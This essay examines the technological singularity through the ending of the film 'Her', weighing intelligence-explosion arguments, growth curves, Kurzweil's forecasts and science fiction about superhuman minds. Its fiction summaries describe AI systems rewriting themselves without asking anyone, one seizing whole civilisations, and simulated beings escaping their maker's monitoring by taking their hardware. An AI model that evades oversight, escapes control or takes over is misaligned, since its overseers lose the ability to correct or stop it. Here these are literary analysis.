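# The singularity in "Her" and beyond: the intelligence explosion, its sceptics, and whether superhuman AI would leave humans

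## What happens in "Her", and the three claims in its ending

The technological singularity, or singularity, is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Writers disagree about what would cause it, but most point to artificial intelligence (AI) that outgrows human intelligence. One influential argument holds that AI could do this by improving itself. The idea of a singularity goes back at least to the 1950s. Sceptics expect progress to run into limits long before life becomes unforeseeable.

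Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), which won the Oscar for best original screenplay according to Writer's Digest's *Putting the Heart in Science Fiction*, gave a wide audience one picture of the singularity. Its machines grow more intelligent for some months and then leave, without conquering anyone. Jonze consulted no computer scientists while writing, and he told Popular Science, in *Her Is the Smartest Movie About Artificial Intelligence In Years*, that he had approached the story as a relationship movie. The ending is therefore neither a forecast nor evidence about real AI, but it is useful to examine because it combines several ideas that are easier to judge separately.

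### The plot

The screenplay of *Her* (Jonze, 2011) is set in Los Angeles, slightly in the future. Theodore Twombly writes other people's love letters for a living and is going through a divorce. He sees an advertisement for OS ONE, billed as the first artificially intelligent operating system, and installs it at home. The setup program asks whether he is social, what kind of voice he wants and how he gets on with his mother. Then a woman's voice greets him. She has just chosen the name Samantha from a book of 180,000 names, which she read in two hundredths of a second. When Theodore asks how she works, she says that her programmers gave her a starting point and that she grows through her experiences.

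Samantha begins with a secretary's work, sorting email and proofreading letters. Before long she and Theodore are a couple. They have been together for a few months when he meets his wife to sign the divorce papers. Samantha joins a book club on physics, composes piano music, and sends a selection of Theodore's letters to a publisher, who accepts it. On an outing with friends she says she no longer minds having no body, because she can be everywhere at once and will not die.

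The change comes during a holiday in a snowbound cabin. Samantha introduces Theodore to Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems in Northern California has created a new, "hyper-intelligent" version of him from his writings and everything else they knew about him. Samantha did not help create this version, but she and Watts are now having a few dozen conversations with each other at once. She tells Theodore that she is changing faster than before and finds it unsettling. Then she asks whether he minds if she and Watts go on "post-verbally", and he can hear only tones and static.

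Later Samantha disappears for part of a day. She tells Theodore that she shut down to install an upgrade she wrote with a group of other systems, which allows them to "move past matter" as the platform they run on. Theodore finally asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others. Over the last few weeks she has also fallen in love with 641, who may not all be among the 8,316. The website Movie Mistakes quotes the same two numbers from the film. Retellings such as Film Colossus's often describe the 8,316 as people, but in the screenplay Theodore asks about people and operating systems together, so the number of humans among them is unknown.

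Soon afterwards Samantha tells Theodore that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and says she lives in those spaces. She tells him it would be hard to explain where she is going, but he should come and find her if he ever gets there. Film Colossus' *Her explained (2013)* also reports that he asks whether she will come back and that she does not know, but the farewell scene in Jonze's screenplay has no such lines. The system that Theodore's friend Amy had befriended has also left, and he and Amy climb to the roof of their building and sit together as the sun comes up.

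### Growth, gap and departure

The ending contains three claims. The first is that AI improves very fast, within months. The second is that the resulting AI far exceeds any human mind. The third is that it then ends its dealings with humans and goes elsewhere, without destroying or ruling them, which can be called abandonment. None of these claims follows from the one before, although in the film each step seems to lead to the next.

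Fast growth can stop before a system reaches the human level. A system that starts at one hundredth of human ability on some scale and doubles every month will have grown 64-fold after six months, but it will still be at 64 per cent of the human level. If growth ends there, the first claim is true and the second is false. A vast gap could also open slowly, over a century of ordinary research, without any one system changing much while its owner used it.

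The step from the gap to the departure is weaker still. A mind that can keep up 8,316 conversations does not need to drop one to do something else, and Samantha says that loving the others takes nothing away from Theodore. Lack of time or attention therefore cannot be the reason she goes, and Jonze offers little other explanation beyond the image of the book. A superhuman mind could instead stay to help or to rule. It could also join with human minds, the outcome expected by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who reviewed the film and rejects its ending. Nor does leaving require a superior mind. In the same film, Amy's husband Charles, an ordinary human, withdraws to a monastery and takes a six-month vow of silence after she ends their marriage.

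Abandonment also requires that the systems want to leave, that they be able to, and that all of them do. Jonze meets the second condition by letting them do without matter, but every known computer needs hardware and energy, so a real AI that left would have to take machines along or find others. The third condition is easy to overlook, but software can be copied. If a few systems had stayed behind, or if the manufacturer had reinstalled OS ONE from its archives, Theodore could soon have had another companion, though not the same one.

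As an illustration, if each of the three claims had a 50% chance of being true given the claims before it, the whole ending would have a one-in-eight chance. Even strong evidence of rapid progress in AI bears directly on only the first claim, and its bearing on the third is indirect.

### The basic terms

Samantha and the other systems write their own upgrade. If the upgraded systems then wrote the next one, that would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones do the next round of work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each system helps to build a better one sooner. If every round took longer than the last, the process would still be recursive self-improvement, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

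A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Samantha's speed-reading of a list of baby names does not meet that definition, since a cheap computer already searches text faster than any person. She comes closer when she works with Watts on feelings that have no words, although the audience has to take that on trust.

A self-improving AI might not speed up as freely as Samantha does, partly because it would need compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops by what the AI improves: its software, the technology of its chips, or the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building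 new factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need the slower loops as well. The systems in Jonze's film avoid this constraint because they stop running on matter.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does when x is zero. The earliest known use of the word for the future of humanity is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs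 as we know them could not go on.

That sentence is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks one sentence earlier but not here, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also apologised for having written the draft in haste to meet a deadline. The passage contains nothing about intelligent machines. Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology* (Fortune, 1955), is about geography and politics. He argued that industry had been able to accelerate safely because it could always spread over a wider area, and that it ran out of room in the first half of the twentieth century.

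### Three meanings that do not fit together

By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for different things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted these uses into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few will expect too little. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the usual example in its entry on the term, which is that more technological revolutions happened in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 before them. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict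 fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

The event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. Yudkowsky attributes it to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and credits him with coining the word "singularity", although Ulam had used it in print long before. The school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about what follows, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess at its level.

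The intelligence explosion school goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky calls himself an advocate. The school's strong claim is that this feedback behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, one initial improvement yields ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements.

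Yudkowsky writes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might make a prediction for 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong version of Vinge's view is right, no such prediction is possible. On the strong version of Good's view, the prediction will be wrong because the trend reflects the pace of human engineers, and progress will be much faster once machines do the engineering. Vinge's and Good's views also contradict each other, since saying that self-improving machines will improve rapidly until they reach physical limits is itself a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

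The strong claim about unpredictability looks like the weakest of the three. A poor chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them, if we know what the machine is trying to achieve. That condition matters for the ending of *Her*, because Theodore cannot grasp Samantha's aims by then. None of the three schools gives a reason to expect abandonment in particular, and if Vinge's strong claim were right, nobody could have such a reason.

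### Exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement about the first two claims is about the shape of a growth curve. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, doubling in equal periods. S-shaped growth starts in nearly the same way but slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, such as the largest population a food supply can support. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5.

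| Year | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | S-shaped (ceiling of 10) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.6 | no finite value |
| 20 | 16 | 7.4 | – |
| 40 | 256 | 9.9 | – |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula 10/(10 − t), where t is the year. Its doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and infinitely many of them fit into the first ten years, so year 10 is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponential column is finite in every year, so anyone who expects both exponential growth and a singularity must place the singularity where they judge that change becomes too fast for people to follow. The S-shaped column grows fastest in year 13 or 14, when it passes half its ceiling. Yudkowsky mentions an older definition that places the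 singularity at such a moment, when technology is developing fastest and is about to slow down. He objects that this kind of definition comes with no argument for why the moment would matter.

Good's chain reaction can follow either of the steeper curves. If each round of improvement multiplies ability by the same factor and takes the same time, growth is exponential. If better machines also finish their rounds faster, growth can be hyperbolic. For example, if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. No real process reaches infinity, and the strong claim as Yudkowsky states it allows for physical limits at which growth must level off. The dispute is over how far above human ability that happens.

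It is hard to tell from early figures which curve a quantity is following. In the table, the three quantities are identical at the start and again in year 5, and the exponential and S-shaped ones are still close in year 9. Human population is a real example. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their curve was a hyperbola, with population equal to a constant divided by the time left until that date. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, it describes population from the year 1 to 1958 extremely accurately.

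In the 1970s and 1980s the equation came closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports, but around 1993 the population began to fall behind the curve, partly because birth rates were dropping. The date was also less firm than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that one can move doomsday to about 2100, adjust one other number in the equation and still get a reasonably good fit. It argues that the model failed to allow for finite resources, an assumption that produces an S-shaped curve.

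The hyperbola also has a limit that would hold even with unlimited food and space. The blogger Scott Alexander points out, in a post that survives in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, that population can at most double in each generation, so its doubling time has a minimum. A self-improving AI would also need some minimum time to train a new model and, if it needed more chips, to build a factory. Better machines might reduce these minimums, but as long as any minimum remains, the doubling time cannot keep getting shorter for ever.

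## Superhuman minds that leave, in other fiction

Science-fiction writers had been sending superhuman minds away for more than thirty years when Jonze's *Her* came out, and they disagreed about who leaves, where they go, why, and what remains for the humans. The idea has a mocking name, "the rapture of the nerds", which The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) credits to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. The name refers to the Christian belief that God will one day lift the faithful out of the world and leave everyone else behind.

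### Who goes, and where

In *Golem XIV*, which the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published in full in 1981, a superhuman machine departs by falling silent. The book is presented as a set of documents about a military supercomputer, with a foreword dated 2027, two of the machine's lectures and an afterword dated 2047. Doppiozero notes that the afterword explains why the book came out unfinished and eighteen years late. The Pentagon had developed the Golem series to fight wars, and an earlier model serves as supreme commander in 2020. Golem XIV becomes far more intelligent than its builders, decides that its military task makes no logical sense, and lectures to humans instead. In Super Doomed Planet's *On Stanislaw Lem's Imaginary Magnitude* (2025), a reviewer sums up the machine's opinion of humans as "we're badly designed!" Golem XIV then stops communicating, and nobody finds out why. The editor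 had wanted to add a third part with its answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, but it fell silent before that could happen.

The same military research produced a second machine, Honest Annie, which Golem ranks far above itself and which does not talk to people. This suggests that machines talk with humans at a middle stage of intelligence and stop at a higher one. But there are only two machines to judge from, and readers learn about Honest Annie largely from Golem. Lem once said that the only trait Golem shares with humans is curiosity. This could explain the silence, if nothing about humans was left to be curious about, although Lem does not give it as the reason.

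In Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), it is the humans who disappear. People can seal themselves inside stasis fields where no time passes, and those who come out after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. The American Interest says the inhabitants fled to unknown transcendent realms, but Vinge's clues are ambiguous, and his characters also consider an alien attack. One of them has spent most of her nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone and has found two other civilisations that vanished in a similar way, again without proof of the cause. If humanity did transcend, it did not abandon the survivors on purpose, because they were in stasis when it happened. Their leaders want to gather enough survivors to bring about a singularity of their own.

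In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge gave superhuman minds a reason to move. In the novel, the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be, and the limit rises with distance from the centre of the galaxy. Near the centre, even human-level thought fails. Earth lies further out, in a region where true AI still cannot exist. Next comes the Beyond, where AI works and ships can travel faster than light, and furthest out is the Transcend. A civilisation that reaches a singularity can become a superintelligent being called a Power, and Powers move to the Transcend, where they do things nobody in the Beyond understands.

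This can look from the Beyond like a loss of interest in lesser minds, but two Powers in the novel take a close interest in them. One rebuilds a dead human to act as its agent. The other, the Blight, which human researchers wake by accident in an old archive, takes over whole civilisations and controls their people. The weapon that finally stops it pushes the region without AI outward by thousands of light years, wrecking thousands of civilisations and killing trillions. So even if superhuman minds generally leave, one exception is enough to endanger everyone else.

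### An escape from a maker

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a short story, has the outline closest to that of *Her*, since its characters are software, improve themselves and escape the man who owns them. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with a processor far faster than any other, wants to breed conscious AI by simulated evolution. The first researcher he tries to hire turns him down. She objects to the suffering and tells him that speed alone will not produce AI, because what she lacks is insight. Cliff goes ahead by brute force. His creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world, where he starves hundreds of millions of tribes until some of them develop language. When he finds them talking about grief, he abolishes death, and since the hardware has no room for a growing population, he abolishes birth too. To have children again, they will have to learn the physics of his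 world and design a better computer.

The Phites can rearrange their own brains. Those who do adopt a new language, which Cliff's linguists fail to decode in six months. At full speed the Phites think millions of times faster than he does. He gives them control of a small laboratory in his basement, and in less than a day they progress from working out chemical bonds to matching human particle physics. Then they create a pocket universe and pull the laboratory and their own processors into it. The opening shrinks until it is smaller than an atom and falls through the Earth, and Cliff wakes up in hospital with burns to sixty per cent of his body.

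The Phites never give their reason for leaving, but it is easy to guess. Cliff had stopped them having children and wanted them as allies in a war he expected to fight. A reviewer quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) found it impossible not to cheer when they got away. Captives need not be much cleverer than their captor to want to escape, and if they have a way out, they can leave as completely as Samantha does. Cliff's chief engineer reckons that the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics when they escaped.

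The Phites also need hardware, unlike Samantha after her upgrade. Cliff's monitoring software would have blocked them from copying themselves out through a data link, so they take the machines they run on. They still may not survive, because they could not run if their processors were floating in a void with no power. Some of Cliff's physicists think the new universe may have enough matter for them to sleep until the first stars light up. Little has changed on Earth, where Cliff has already licensed the technology and expects a rival to have a processor by now. In the last lines he lies in bed looking forward to a universe of his own, for which he will need workers.

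### Superhuman minds that stay

In Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the superhuman minds force humans to leave instead of leaving themselves. The minds, which humans call the Vile Offspring, take over the inner solar system and convert its planets into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Humans cannot compete in the economy these minds run. The survivors live in floating cities on Saturn, where Amber Macx stands for election on a promise to build a starship before the Offspring turn everyone into computer parts. She estimates that the humans have at most a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She loses to a party that prefers to stay, but some humans do escape after the digitised minds of spiny lobsters offer them passage.

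Amber also thinks a singularity usually stays close to home, because anyone who leaves loses bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry) and suffers from latency (the time a signal takes to arrive). She puts the solar system at about six light-hours across. Light needs more than four years to reach the nearest star, about six thousand times as long, so a mind that moved there could no longer take part in quick exchanges at home. The faster it thought, the longer the wait would seem. Amber offers this as a guess and expects that a few transcendent minds did leave their home systems. Her argument is also weaker against a whole community that leaves together, as the operating systems do in *Her*, because they take most of their conversation partners with them and lose only their conversations with humans.

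Other authors combine the roles differently. In Stross's *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise*, an AI called the Eschaton appears, and human societies end up scattered across the galaxy without having agreed to go. In Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996) and his other novels about a society called the Culture, vastly superhuman Minds live among humans and treat them kindly. A departure can also be incomplete. The Miami University Campus Store's page for *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a novel by Stross and Cory Doctorow, describes a cloud of minds around the sun that has "largely sworn off" its relatives on Earth. Occasionally one of these minds sends Earth the plans for a technology that could wreck whole industries, and a jury of randomly chosen humans must decide whether to release it.

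| Story | Who leaves | Where to | Reason given | What remains for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lem, *Golem XIV* | A supercomputer, by falling silent | Unknown | None | Its lectures and an unfinished book |
| Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* | Nearly all of humanity | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps transcendence, perhaps an attack | An empty Earth and a few survivors |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Civilisations that become Powers | The outer galaxy | Greater minds are possible there | The Beyond, at the mercy of any Power that turns back |
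| Egan, *Crystal Nights* | Simulated beings | A universe they made | None; they want children and have a cruel maker | The technology, and a maker ready to start again |
| Stross, *Accelerando* | Some of the humans | Other stars | To avoid becoming computer parts | No safe place in the solar system |
| Jonze, *Her* | All the operating systems | Somewhere beyond matter | Human life has become too slow | One another |

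Of these works, only *Her* has a departing mind give the gap between itself and humans as its reason for leaving. Egan's beings leave over a grievance, and Vinge's Powers leave for a region where the physics suits them better. If the physics of *A Fire Upon the Deep* were the same everywhere, the Powers would have no reason to move, however intelligent they were.

### Why departure suits an author

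A superhuman character is difficult for an author to keep in a story. She could quickly solve everyone's problems, which would leave little plot, and she would have to say things that no human could have thought of. Having her leave avoids both difficulties and gives the author an ending.

Vinge ran into this problem early, after writing "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee whom the American government connects to a computer, and who by mistake gains access to everything the government knows. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with the same enhancement. He later recalled that when he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor who had published the first story, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Vinge came to agree, holding that writers cannot realistically portray a mind much greater than their own. In his 1993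 essay on the singularity, he added that science-fiction writers had been among the first to feel the difficulty. Yudkowsky's point about predicting Deep Blue's moves also applies to writing dialogue for such a mind.

The other stories mostly support him, because their authors keep the superhuman mind out of sight. Vinge has a Power act through a human agent. Inside Egan's simulation, one of the improved Phites says a few words to the hero in its new language. He does not understand them and bluffs, and Egan does not translate. Stross hides a superintelligence inside a pet cat, which can be rude and evasive without having to be profound. Lem takes the risk of letting his machine speak at length, and the reviewer at Super Doomed Planet compares it to the world's worst hero from a novel by Robert Heinlein, who is known for characters who lecture. Banks's Minds are livelier, but a reader could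 fairly say that they are witty people with far greater resources.

Vinge's claim goes too far as a general rule, though. A novelist can spend a week on a reply that a character gives in a second, and can ask a physicist for help with it, so the character can think faster and know more than the novelist does. A novelist can also describe what a superhuman mind achieves. Egan can show that the Phites made a universe even though he doesn't know how to make one. But he cannot supply a thought that is beyond him, or a motive that only such a thought would explain.

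Samantha's farewell is a good test because she has to give her reasons. Her image of a book she reads ever more slowly is a fine one, but a human wrote it and a human audience follows it at once. On Vinge's account, this was unavoidable. Jonze seems to know that, since he turns her talk with Alan Watts into tones and static and has her say that her destination would be hard to explain. Still, a superhuman mind might well choose simple words for Theodore, just as a mathematician telling a five-year-old why she is moving abroad would leave out her theorems.

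A translation for Theodore may leave out most of Samantha's actual reasons, so we can learn little from her speech, and the test cannot show that Jonze got her wrong. Jonze had no access to those reasons either. His line about the book shows how he imagined a great difference in speed would feel, and a difference in speed is the part of superintelligence that a human author can imagine best.

### Three ways to read the farewell

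The reading closest to Jonze's own idea of a relationship movie is that the departure is a break-up. Samantha's exit follows the pattern of the human separations around it, in which two people grow at different rates until one has to leave. Her 641 other loves are like an affair, and the upgrade is like a new circle of friends. This reading explains why she leaves without a theory of superintelligence. Its weakness is that all the operating systems leave together, although some owners must have been getting on well with theirs and others presumably only wanted help with tasks such as sorting email.

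Samantha's departure can also be read as a kindness to Theodore, though her farewell gives this reading little support. A companion who never tires and can talk to thousands of people at once could easily become the only one he ever wanted, and after she leaves he goes to find Amy. But when Samantha asks him to let her go, the reason she gives is about her own life: she can't live in his book any more, however much she wants to. A mind chiefly concerned with his welfare might have warned him earlier or left him a gentler substitute. And even if leaving was right for Theodore, that wouldn't explain why it suited every other customer on the same day.

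A more suspicious reading is that the ending puts humans back in charge without making them do anything. By the last third of the film, the operating systems have resurrected a philosopher and rewritten their own foundations, apparently without asking anyone. The story could have explored who should supervise them. Instead they vanish, and two people watch the sun rise over a city that belongs to humans again. Theodore, who writes other people's letters for a living, writes one to his former wife in his own name. This reading explains why the ending feels restful, but it overstates how much control the humans recover, since the machines chose to leave and the humans could not have stopped them.

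### Fiction as evidence

A vivid story can affect a forecast more than it should. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that discussions of AI kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though these films were past cases to learn from. An author makes up every event in a story, so the events are not observations, and the author doesn't have to say how probable they are. People know this, but when they start from a film, they still end up discussing whether AI will be like it.

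The warning applies especially to departures, because authors have the craft reasons described above for writing them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that real superhuman AI would leave. If authors would write departure endings equally often whether or not that were true, another hundred such stories should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. A large number of these stories is evidence about what makes a good ending. Detail also misleads, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full.

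Readers disagree about what Stross's *Accelerando* shows. The American Interest called it the quintessential singularity novel. A reviewer at Fourmilab found its scenario essentially the same as Ray Kurzweil's, which is true of the growth in computing power but not of the fate of the humans, since Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and Stross has them run from it. A forum post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, treats the novel as a worked example of AI surpassing the human level with fairly good results. Stross, however, has said that horrible things are happening in the background, and that most of humanity dies and then comes back in mutilated form. Because the novel can be read as an example of either a nice outcome or a dreadful one, it is a poor guide to how likely either is.

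One way stories can still help a forecaster is by showing that a set of claims is consistent. *Crystal Nights* gives a fairly complete account of software that leaves, including how it gets its hardware out and why its owner fails to stop it. The escape depends on speculative physics, but a reader can see which physics and argue about it. Jonze names no mechanism for the upgrade that moves "past matter", so a reader can't check whether it makes sense. Even so, coherence is easy to achieve, since an author can always leave out the awkward part.

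Stories are good at exposing unnoticed assumptions. Someone who has seen only *Her* may assume that a greater mind would find somewhere better to be. Amber Macx's complaint about slow signals shows that this needs an argument. The minds that pester Earth in *The Rapture of the Nerds* expose another assumption, that those who leave will stay away.

### "Her" in the AI industry

Some people who build AI have taken the film as a description of a product. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, laugh and change its tone. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted the single word "her" that day. One of the available voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha.

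Johansson objected in a statement a week later. She said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she had declined. Two days before the launch he had contacted her agent to ask her to reconsider, but OpenAI released the voice before they could talk. Her lawyers asked OpenAI how it had made Sky, and the company withdrew the voice. OpenAI said that Sky's voice was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. Altman's post made that last claim harder to believe, although it shows only that he had the film in mind on the day of the launch.

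## Kurzweil's forecast: exponential growth and the merger of humans with AI

Ray Kurzweil judged *Her* as a forecast and compared its dates with his own. He is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud to blind people and for recognising speech, and PC Gamer gives his job title at Google as "principal researcher and AI visionary". He has published predictions with dates since the 1980s, and two have become famous. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045. By then, he expects humans to have merged with AI, so it will not outpace them.

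Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects the singularity to look like a rupture mainly to people who have not enhanced their minds. He bases both dates on a claim about history that he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to make the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips, so a better chip speeds up work on its successor. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on developing computing as it becomes cheaper and more useful, and the extra money raises the growth rate itself.

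Kurzweil argues that people misjudge exponential growth because a short stretch of the curve looks like a straight line. He cites the human genome, for example. In 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the output doubles every year, it ends in the fourteenth year.

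The best evidence for the law is the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend is older than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to chips.

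In his account, each of these five technologies followed an S-curve, levelling off as it neared its physical limits. Before progress stopped, engineers moved to another technology with higher limits, and the successive S-curves together formed one exponential. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which makes it exponential. Next he lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N times V. Now the growth rate also rises exponentially, and he calls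 the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has a slip, since it puts the square of time in the exponent, and that would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. The equation itself does lead to a double exponential.)

He fitted a double exponential formula to his data. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
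| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

In the model, a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, the same two loops can produce much slower growth.

In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that the curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic graph. Talking to Science Friday about his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he instead called it an absolutely straight line on such a graph, which means a constant doubling time. Other measurements show even slower growth. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI compared 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

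Kurzweil also extends the law from computing to technical progress in general, whose rate he thinks doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total matches a calculation that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years. A bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general, so it is hard to see how anyone could check either number.

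### From computing power to human-level AI

To get from this curve to a date for AI, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. The estimate is rough, but he points out that even a large error would move the date by only a few years. If the brain needed 100 times as much, yearly doubling would make up the difference in under seven years. If computing power doubled only every two and a half years, though, it would take almost seventeen.

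Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail and copying how it works. Nanobots, robots no bigger than a blood cell, would eventually scan it from inside. In 2005 he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, meaning that people exchanging text with it could not tell it from a human.

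AI developers mostly took an approach other than copying a scanned brain. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text. Kurzweil partly foresaw this. In 2001 he predicted that computers would be able to read on their own by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029. In 2024 he told Science Friday that it would probably come sooner but that he saw no reason to change his prediction. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that it would certainly come by 2029 at the latest, according to Cha's report in the South Korean newspaper Kukmin Ilbo, *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*. He is less consistent about what he expects AI to do by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, quotes him as saying that an AI will by that date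 "do everything that any human being can do". That is a much harder test than imitating a person in a text conversation, which requires no practical skills such as plumbing or surgery.

### 2045 and the merger

Kurzweil gets the year 2045 from another multiplication. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, a few years earlier than in his 2001 formula. He takes this to be about the capacity of all living human brains together. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will buy a billion such units, adding a billion times humanity's capacity in a year. He judged this profound enough to count as the singularity. As with any exponential, the date depends on judgement, and someone who thought a thousand times humanity's capacity was enough would put it fifteen or twenty years earlier.

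Kurzweil expects humans to share in this growth by merging with AI. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) reports that he expects nanobots in the early 2030s to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the cortex, the part we think with, to computers in the cloud. The biological part of a person's mind has a roughly fixed capacity, but he expects the machine part to at least double in power every year, so that before long it does most of the thinking. In a Guardian interview quoted by Mediafax, he said that this would increase our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he promised a billionfold increase by the same year.

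A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, but one doubling a year from 2029 to 2045 gives only 16, an increase of about 65,500 times. Kurzweil's 2001 formula, in which the doubling time shrinks, gives a roughly two-millionfold increase in computing per dollar over the same period. The millionfold figure therefore fits the upward-bending curve of 2001 better than the straight line he described later, unless people also spend far more on each mind.

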